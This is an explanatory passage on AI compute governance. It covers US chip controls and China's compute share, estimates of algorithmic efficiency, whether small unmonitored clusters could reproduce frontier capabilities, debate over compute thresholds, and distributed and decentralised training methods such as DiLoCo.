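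Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

One reason for the gap is that Chinese chip factories can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. They use older machines instead, which need several exposures to make the finest patterns. Each additional step takes time and can introduce defects, so a factory gets fewer working chips from the same equipment.

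The other reason is that China has almost no domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, and the United States restricted China's imports of it in December 2024. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, according to Epoch AI. Huawei could still increase its production, but Nvidia would increase its own faster.

China has no comparable shortage of electricity. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and Chhabra concludes that China meaningfully lags only in computing power. Chips that use a lot of electricity are therefore less of a handicap there than they would be elsewhere, and it is reasonable to attribute the shortage of computing power to the supply of chips.

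### How DeepSeek trained with less

The Chinese company DeepSeek became the best-known example of doing more with limited hardware when it released its V3 model in December 2024. It reported training the model in under two months on 2,048 H800s. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one word fragment, an arrangement called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments, so the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and fragment gives:

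- With 37 billion parameters in use: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- With all 671 billion in use: 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

The arrangement cut the arithmetic for a model of that size about eighteenfold, although a model that used every parameter would probably have been more capable. DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster. To cope with the H800's slow links, the engineers sent each fragment to experts on no more than four servers and scheduled data transfers while the chips were calculating.

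V3 shows that good engineering can overcome much of a limit on link speed. But it was trained on H800s, which Nvidia designed and could legally sell to China until October 2023, so it isn't evidence that China can manage without American hardware. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them on far larger clusters.

More recent Chinese models seem to have relied on better chips. In November 2026 researchers found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such traces alone can't show whether a company smuggled or rented the chips. But Chinese financing documents, which Moonshot disputes, indicate that the company rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller.

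### China's share of the world's AI computing

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents make up a third of China's computing. That would mean China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, or 10% of the world's total, and would have had 6 or 7% without smuggling. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented remotely provide almost half of China's AI computing. The controls have limited how much computing China has, but evasion has nearly doubled the amount it would have had from legal purchases and its own factories.

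The controls may not fully explain China's small share. Its six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, so they might not have been able to match American spending even without the controls. But with more chips, they could have served more customers and earned more.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

The best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. For example, OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, in January 2025.

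The gap doesn't seem to have widened in 2026. Epoch AI found in a separate comparison that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the best Chinese models, open or closed, should be at least that close.

The size of the gap in months depends on how researchers measure it, because companies release models at irregular intervals. Suppose an American model scores 140 in January, a better one scores 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind the weaker American model and three months behind the stronger one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through the American scores. The line reaches 145 in about April, which makes the gap six months.

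Test scores can make the gap look even smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the two countries' top models at 2.7%, Caixin Global (2026) reported. But two models can score similarly on a test that is fairly easy for both and still differ a lot on harder work. Also, if progress is speeding up, a constant gap in months means a growing gap in ability.

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. If the two countries' largest runs also differed sevenfold, China would reach a given size of run about 15 months after the United States. The measured average delay is about half that, so Chinese developers must have made up the difference in other ways, such as using efficient methods, renting chips, and training on the answers of American models (distillation). Nobody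 has reliably separated these effects.

### Do the controls work?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the controls work and need tightening. It says that Chinese companies have talented researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, and that only a shortage of computing holds them back. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies blame the controls for that shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. These statements are credible because a company trying to attract investors and customers gains little by admitting that it can't get enough hardware.

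Anthropic attributes the small gap between models mainly to leaks, including distillation. According to one study that Anthropic cites, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing as China if the US government closed the leaks. Anthropic thinks the US lead could then grow to between 12 and 24 months. By the same calculation as before, an elevenfold advantage corresponds to a lead of about 18 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but its claim can be tested without trusting the company. If the gap is still four to seven months after the November rule has had a year or two to take effect, Anthropic will have been wrong about the importance of the leaks.

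Critics reply that four years of controls have gained the United States less than a year and helped to create a competitor. Huang, whose company loses sales because of the controls, called them a failure in May 2025 and said they had pushed Chinese firms to develop their own chips faster. The US government blocked chips, the machines that make them and the components of those machines, which gave China a reason to replace the entire supply chain. Chinese buyers who would have preferred Nvidia now give Huawei a large and dependable market. China's restrictions on H20 imports, and the small number of H200s that have arrived, suggest that Washington can't easily reverse this by permitting sales again.

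Anthropic answers that China was already spending heavily on chip independence, under programmes that began years before the controls, and sees little sign that this spending will challenge the American lead. Huawei's output, less than 4% of Nvidia's, supports that view for now. Controls on machinery probably matter more here than controls on chips. A ban on chips alone would raise demand for Huawei's products, but the ban on machinery and memory limits how much of that demand Huawei can meet.

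The disagreement is partly about when superintelligence will arrive. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and Huawei is very unlikely to catch up by then, so even a lead of several months could be valuable on that schedule. If superintelligence is fifteen years away, the growth of an independent Chinese supply chain is a more serious drawback, because it would leave the United States and its allies unable to restrict the world's supply of AI chips without China's agreement.

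## How fast does the hardware needed for a given ability shrink?

Chinese developers partly made up for their shortage of chips with more efficient methods, which would also help anyone trying to evade a limit on computing. Such a limit restricts chips or operations, but the danger comes from what the finished model can do. If developers learn to reach the same ability with a third of the operations, an unchanged limit will allow models that used to require three times as many operations as it permits.

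Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. It improves through better model designs and training procedures, and most estimates also count better training data. How fast it grows largely determines how long a limit on hardware can stay effective, and published estimates of that rate differ greatly.

### Measuring the rate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, the amount of text it trained on, and how well it predicted unfamiliar text. They started from a standard formula for a model's prediction error:

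*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of word fragments in the training text, and *E* is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants. More parameters or more text reduce the error, with diminishing returns.

Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and extra text, multiplying the effective *N* and *D* by fixed factors each year. They chose the factors that best fitted the data. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so the two gains multiply. If effective parameters and effective text each doubled every 16 months, the compute needed for a given error would halve every eight months.

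The compute needed for a given ability fell an estimated 2.8-fold a year, halving about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly falls of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out improvements in later stages of training.

The method falsely assumes that all developers in a given year are equally good. If the developers with the best methods also had the most chips, the formula could attribute an improvement to the wrong cause. Ho discusses this objection in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI and accepts that it might be devastating, since the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 paper's estimate.

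A simpler method is to pick a test score, find the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and see how fast that compute falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* did this for recent models at several score levels and found a median fall of 16-fold a year. This measures how quickly others can catch up with an ability already demonstrated. It includes the later stages of training and any help from existing models, so it should give a higher number. The result is also very sensitive to a few unusual models, and the paper's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

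Ho's own best guess in the essay, for all stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. Tadepalli (2026) found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of this rate differ by an order of magnitude.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

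These estimates assume that an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same fraction for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by removing well-known improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and together they saved less than the separate results would suggest, because they overlapped.

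The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues explained the gains since 2012 with three factors:

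- The change from LSTMs to transformers gave a factor of 352.
- A better balance between parameters and training text gave 3.7.
- All the improvements that work equally well at any scale gave 2.6.

Together these gains come to roughly 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The 2024 study had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period. At only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain was perhaps 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware over a decade. The paper concludes that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small ones.

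This offers little reassurance, because the people most likely to evade a limit probably wouldn't be small in the study's sense. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, do 10¹⁶ operations in under two seconds and 1.3 × 10²² in about 24 days. An owner of such a cluster would already get nearly all the benefit of the transformer, so the finding applies better to a hobbyist with a laptop.

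It does suggest that future gains may be harder to get under a limit. Gundlach and colleagues note that an improvement that matters at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers without big clusters could overlook it. A literature review described by Epoch AI found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If so, a cap on training slows the search for methods that would undermine the cap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that limiting research while letting compute grow would probably be ineffective, since bigger runs would keep getting more out of methods developers already know.

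There are two reasons to be cautious about this trend. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the trend is extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test the effect of data, and Ho thinks that better data may account for most of the recent progress. Anyone can copy a well-filtered collection of text, and it may help small models as much as large ones.

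Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses a public contest to study small models. Entrants train a copy of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as fast as possible on eight H100s. They all use the same data, and winning methods are published. Efficiency at this size has improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, or about 2.2-fold after a rough allowance for better data. Some of the winning methods work only at this size.

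### When could sixteen chips train another GPT-4?

Sixteen H100s running all year do about 2 × 10²³ operations. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵, a hundred times as many. If training efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the sixteen H100s can train an equally good model in a year once *g*^*t* = 100, which takes *t* = ln 100 / ln *g* years.

| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Wait after GPT-4 |
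|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | A cautious assumption | 11 years |
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach's GPT-2 contest | 10 years |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' experiments | 6 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 4 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's guess for all training | 2 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI's forecast for catching up | 18 months |

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an unmonitored cluster could match GPT-4 in about 2027. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, suggests that the compute needed falls faster than that. According to Epoch AI, it took about as much compute to train as GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion word fragments, which by the usual rule comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations, or a year and a half of work for sixteen H100s. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, gpt-oss-20b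 got 62%, while a mid-2023 version of GPT-4 got 31%.

On that test, developers therefore cut the necessary compute by a factor of more than 60 in less than two and a half years, which is at least fivefold a year. The comparison favors the small model in some ways. It works through a problem at length before answering, which GPT-4 didn't do, and OpenAI could use much larger models to prepare the small model's training data. The small model may also be weaker than GPT-4 in areas the test doesn't cover, such as knowledge of obscure facts.

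The sixteen chips would also have to do the many trial runs that developers usually make before the final one, unless the small group could copy a published method. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and estimated that some companies use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers. This gap would protect a treaty at first, but an employee who passed on a company's methods could give a hidden project several years' worth of progress at once, even if all research had stopped on the day the treaty took effect.

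In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments might find and confiscate hidden chips, but they can't make people forget a method.

### Cheaper chips

Chips also get cheaper, which adds to the effect of better methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the computing speed of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew 1.4-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth at about 1.5-fold a year over six decades.

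Gundlach calculates a faster recent rate, but the calculation compares speeds at different numerical precisions. In 2019 one of Google's chip systems performed 420 trillion 16-bit operations a second for $8 an hour, and in 2024 an H100 performed 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second for $3.44 an hour, about 11 times as many per dollar. The H100 is about half as fast at 16 bits, so the like-for-like gain is between five- and sixfold over five years, or again 1.4-fold a year.

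If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year and the price of compute falls 1.4-fold, the cost of that ability falls about 4.2-fold a year. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. After five years at this rate, training an equally capable model would cost around $75,000. Training the largest version of GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024.

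As chips get cheaper, more people can afford enough of them to break a limit on operations, even though the limit itself stays the same. If the price of computing keeps falling at the historical rate, hardware as fast as sixteen H100s would cost about $90,000 in 2030 and $16,000 in 2035. A treaty that sent all new AI chips to monitored sites could keep black-market prices much higher. It would have less effect on gaming chips, which would keep improving unless the treaty covered them too.

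### Efficiency helps the leaders as well

Small developers don't necessarily catch up when methods and chips improve for everyone. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, where more people can afford any given level of ability, from a performance effect, where the same budget buys a better model. A company that spends a thousand times as much as a university benefits from both, so it reaches each new ability first and has a better model by the time the university gets there.

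This is the best argument for watching only large developers. If the most dangerous new abilities always appear first in the biggest models, governments get some warning before anyone else can reproduce them. They could use that time to fix vulnerable software or stock medicines, and the leading developers could use their better models to help. Pilz and colleagues admit that defence may not work in every field. A very good model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model had designed.

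The leaders lose their advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra spending now barely improves them, and anyone can match the best of them.

A legal cap on training would have a similar effect, because the leaders could no longer spend more to stay ahead. Grok 4's training run took about 2,500 times as many operations as sixteen H100s can do in a year. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the owner of those chips would need about seven years to match Grok 4. The largest run allowed under the draft treaty would take only five times as many operations as those chips can do in a year, so the owner could match the resulting model after about 18 months.

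The cap would greatly delay new abilities. But once an ability appeared in a legal training run, governments would have perhaps a year and a half, instead of seven years, before people with unmonitored hardware could reproduce it. Defenders would still have the large models trained before the treaty, which would help until better methods let new small models overtake them.

### What already runs on one machine

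People can use a model that someone else has trained. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best open-weight models able to run on a single gaming card, costing under $2,500, matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. If each parameter takes four bits, a model of that size needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, half of what the card has.

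The real gap is probably somewhat longer, because developers of small models often optimise them for well-known tests. Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier, with an average lag of four months, but they lag further on more specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in computer hacking and about seven months in judging from photographs how far someone has got in assembling furniture.

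Six months is not much protection if the ability is dangerous. In October 2026 the same institute reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. According to Barnett, the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and sixteen H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of fast memory. The clusters that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could therefore run the best open models as well as train small ones.

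### Learning from a larger model

Small models have improved so quickly partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". The student can learn more from each example than it would from ordinary text, because the teacher can supply a probability for every possible next word, not just the word that came next. A developer who can't see those probabilities can still train on the teacher's written answers.

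An early example was DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, even though DistilBERT's training method required BERT.

A rule that counts only the operations used to train the student model would underestimate the computation behind it, because it would leave out the teacher's training. The draft treaty would leave existing models available as teachers, and owners of small clusters could keep making better copies of them for years. Distillation alone would help much less in surpassing the best teacher.

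### More computing per answer

Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run by letting it compute for longer when it answers. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, checks them and tries other approaches before it replies. Each word fragment it writes takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 3 × 10¹³ operations for an answer of 500 fragments and forty times as many for an answer of 20,000.

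Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching from conventional to reasoning models helped about as much as ten times more pretraining. On some tests, then, a reasoning model trained at the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations might do as well as a conventional one trained with 10²⁵. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the gain as equal to the transformer's, at least on some tests. It also reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because the company focused on the later stages of training with a smaller model.

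How much this weakens a limit on training depends on how much computing the dangerous uses need. If a modest model became dangerous after an hour of work on a few chips, inspectors would have to watch inference everywhere. Barnett points out that if dangerous use needed thousands of chips, it might be feasible only at large sites, which inspectors would already be monitoring. They would then have to look for dangerous inference at those sites as well as forbidden training.

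### The dispute over training thresholds

Some researchers doubt that laws should refer to training compute at all, because so much else affects what a model can do. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. She recommended that governments that use thresholds anyway adjust them over time and combine compute with other measures of risk.

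In *Training Compute Thresholds*, published the same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler agreed that compute is a crude measure of risk and defended thresholds only as a first filter. Developers know a model's compute in advance, so it can be used to pick out models that deserve closer examination. Heim and Koessler would then base the requirements for developers on tests of what their models can do.

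The evidence since then supports Hooker's description of the problem. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, a model near the top of the range used compute about 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations could therefore miss a model as capable as another trained with several times as much compute. But Heim and Koessler's filter can tolerate such errors, because the developer of a harmless model it catches has to do only some extra testing, and regulators can add a dangerous model it misses.

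Such errors matter more under a cap, because a run's legality depends only on the number of operations, with no second test. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore works for laws like the EU's but offers little support for a ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations. The draft treaty's very low limit prevents more of the dangerous runs but also forbids many harmless ones.

### From cheap copies to a cheap superintelligence

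There is good evidence that the compute needed for every past ability has fallen rapidly, but it doesn't follow that a superintelligence will soon be within reach of a small cluster. People who think hardware controls are hopeless often argue that it does, on the grounds that superintelligence is another ability.

The measured rates are for abilities that somebody had already reached, usually with a much larger model. Later developers knew the result was possible, could often read how it was done, and could train on the output of models that already had the ability. The developers of the first superintelligence would have none of these advantages.

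Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell fiftyfold between early 2023 and early 2025. But the compute used to train the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the same period, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. The researchers attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to scale. Their data end in March 2025, before GPT-5 surpassed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so scale may explain less of the most recent progress.

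The argument also leaves out a starting point. To predict from a rate of decline when a small amount of hardware will be enough, one must know how much is needed now. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence with present methods, or whether any amount would be enough. The table shows how long it would be before sixteen H100s could do the training in a year, under three guesses about the compute needed now. The lowest guess, 10²⁸, is about twenty times Grok 4's training compute.

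| Operations needed today | At 1.5-fold a year | At 3-fold a year | At 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 27 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 10³⁰ | 38 years | 14 years | 7 years |
| 10³² | 49 years | 18 years | 9 years |

The range from 5 to 49 years is too wide to support either side. A ten-year treaty might be safe in most of these cases or fail in several. The calculation also assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate under a treaty, although a ban on large runs and some research would probably slow that improvement.

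A superintelligence may not always need a large cluster. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence evidently doesn't require much power, and somebody may find a far more efficient method than today's. That possibility is a good reason to doubt that hardware controls could prevent superintelligence permanently, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could delay it by ten years, because nobody knows when such a method might be found.

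The evidence on copying models with little computing matters much more once a superintelligence exists. If one government or company trained one, even at enormous expense, others would know it was possible and might obtain its output or the model itself. The fast rates of catching up could then apply, and a hardware limit that had kept everyone else from building the first superintelligence might delay a second by only a few years.

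## Can one large training run be spread over many places?

Searching for big buildings and heavy electricity use only works if developers have to gather their chips in one place. Inspectors could also tolerate some missing chips if hardware scattered among many owners were useless for a large run. Both assumptions used to be fairly safe. But companies have now trained models across separate data centres, and groups of strangers have trained smaller models over the internet. The largest of those smaller models took only about a thousandth as much computing to train as Grok 4.

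### Why the chips normally sit side by side

The simplest way to split up a training run is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works on a different part of the same batch of text. Each group then calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the best small adjustment to every parameter. The groups average their gradients, make the same adjustment to every copy, and start on the next batch. Without the averaging, the copies would become different models.

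A gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so the exchanges are enormous. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second:

- Each exchange moves about twice 671 billion numbers of 32 bits each, or 4.3 × 10¹³ bits, which takes about 8 days.
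- Training on 14.8 trillion word fragments in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 exchanges.
- The whole run would therefore take more than 5,000 years.

A model that large doesn't fit on one chip either, so developers also split each copy between chips, which have to exchange intermediate results even more often. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same building exchange tens of gigabytes a second. An internet connection of a few hundred megabits a second is roughly ten thousand times slower than the links inside a server.

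In conventional training, every chip must also wait for the slowest one. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty processors or memory. The owner of a data centre can replace a broken chip and restart from a saved copy, but a run that depended on strangers' machines would stop far more often.

### Letting each site work alone

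Low-communication methods let each site train by itself for much longer. In the basic version, called local SGD after the standard training procedure (stochastic gradient descent), each site makes many adjustments to its own copy, and then the sites average their copies. Google DeepMind improved on this in 2023 with DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low Communication. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe how it works:

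1. All *M* sites start with the same parameters, θ, and each takes its own share of the training text.
2. Each site adjusts its copy *H* times without contacting the others.
3. Site *m* then calculates how far its copy has moved: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / *M*.
5. A second optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model. It has momentum, meaning that it carries over part of the direction from earlier rounds, and this gives much better models than plain averaging.
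6. Every site copies the new parameters and begins the next round.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, show how much time sites can save by synchronising less often. Suppose a site needs 4 seconds to process a batch and 60 seconds to synchronise over the internet. If it synchronises after every batch, its chips work for 4 of every 64 seconds, or about 6% of the time. If it synchronises after every 500 batches, they work for 2,000 of every 2,060 seconds, or 97%.

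Later versions remove other bottlenecks. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into pieces and sends them at different times while training continues, so the connection never has to carry the whole model at once. Decoupled DiLoCo doesn't wait for slow or broken sites. A central server merges whichever updates have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text.

Sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that used a method called SparseLoCo. In each block of 4,096 numbers, a site sends only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The site adds most of what it left out to its next update, so small changes that persist are eventually sent. Because the sites also communicated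 only once every 30 steps, they sent over 4,000 times less data than if they had exchanged full gradients at every step.

### What training at a distance costs

The copies diverge between exchanges, so their average is usually a little worse than the model a single cluster would have produced. The loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, developers would need about six times as much compute as in one data centre to get the same result, but that estimate extrapolates far beyond what anyone has measured.

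Douillard and colleagues found little or no loss when they trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters with eight separate groups of chips. The models did as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones. The two findings may be compatible, since a third less compute would lower such scores only slightly. Kryś and colleagues also cite evidence that DiLoCo works better as models get larger. Google has since trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

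Google developed the newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, mainly to cope with hardware failures rather than distance. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year on average, one fails every 26 seconds. In Google's simulations, a cluster of that size did useful work 58% of the time with conventional training and 88% with Decoupled DiLoCo. The largest companies will therefore probably keep improving these methods even if nobody wants to avoid regulation.

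### Distributed and decentralised training

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two uses of these methods. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates hardware at several distant sites. In decentralised training, many independent owners contribute hardware, and no central organisation coordinates them. The two create different problems for governments, although people often use the terms interchangeably.

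Distributed training makes it harder to see how large a run is. An inspector at one site, or a cloud company that rents out part of the hardware, may not know that the work is part of a much larger run, so regulators would have to combine information from many places. They could then inspect or fine the company responsible, or order it to stop, but decentralised training may have no such company. It could also spread powerful models to many more people, because groups that could never afford a large cluster could pool their hardware to train one.

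### One training run across a continent

Leading companies already use distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, although neither company has published the distances between its sites. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Companies spread out training mainly to get enough electricity, since it is easier to find a few hundred megawatts in each of many places than several gigawatts in one.

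Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Each plant has 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together the sites would have 10 gigawatts, enough to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4, in about 100 days.

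The analysts assume ordinary data parallelism, in which the sites exchange gradients after every batch, so the plan doesn't need DiLoCo. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and need about 1.8 million updates, which leaves a little under five seconds for each. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, the sites would have to complete each exchange in about a quarter of a second. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Sending the gradients would take another fifth of a second if each link carried 6 petabits a second, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

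Epoch AI estimates that such a network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres and another $150 billion for the servers. A shortage of power in any one place is therefore unlikely to stop companies from training larger models. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses when possible, because long links can fail, cables across several states need many permits, and a future training method might require closer connections.

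Distributed training on this scale gets around the limits of the electricity grid, but a government looking for large data centres could easily find it. Even the smallest site would use about seven times as much power as the building at Horinger that analysts identified from satellite images, and workers would have to lay thousands of kilometres of cable.

### What independent owners have trained together

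Decentralised runs have been much smaller. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. At its peak, the run used 14 sites on several continents, each with eight H100s. The sites trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about 8 minutes synchronising. The model scored 33% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. A checkpoint of Consilience, a larger model from the start-up Nous Research, scored 24%.

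Both of those organisers chose who could take part, but Covenant-72B was open to anyone with suitable hardware, usually at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. It began training in September 2025, according to Templar's *checkpoint one*. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with about 17 in an average round. Their chips worked for 20 minutes at a time and then synchronised in 70 seconds, so they were busy about 94% of the time.

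The organisers paid participants through a blockchain, which gave people a reason to send in fake or copied work. A program called a validator therefore tested whether an update improved the model on small samples of text. If the update helped more on random text than on the participant's assigned text, the participant got a negative score.

The finished model scored 67% on MMLU, slightly more than Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B, but did worse than Llama on some other tests. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter (*ImportAI 449*) that the model would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

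DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require every site to hold the whole model, which excludes most home computers. Avraham and colleagues, who work for the start-up Pluralis, instead divided their model's layers into seven groups and gave each machine one group. The machines pass intermediate results along the chain, compressed about a hundredfold. Splitting a model this way gets easier as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between layers but quadruples the arithmetic within them.

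Pluralis trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model this way in 2026, on 330 machines, most with consumer graphics chips. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, and the system got 63% as much training from each unit of computing power as an H100 cluster would have. About 19 H100s in one room could have done the same amount of arithmetic in the same time.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over many places, because each machine can generate attempts at a task on its own and send back only the attempts and their scores. In 2025, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts used four times as much computing as those adjusting the model. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from, though the scattered hardware may not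 be the reason.

| Model | Parameters | Training operations | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved sites at once |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | About 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Retrained an existing model | More than 800 machines |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 5 × 10²³ | At least 70, about 17 at a time |
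| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | About 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines |

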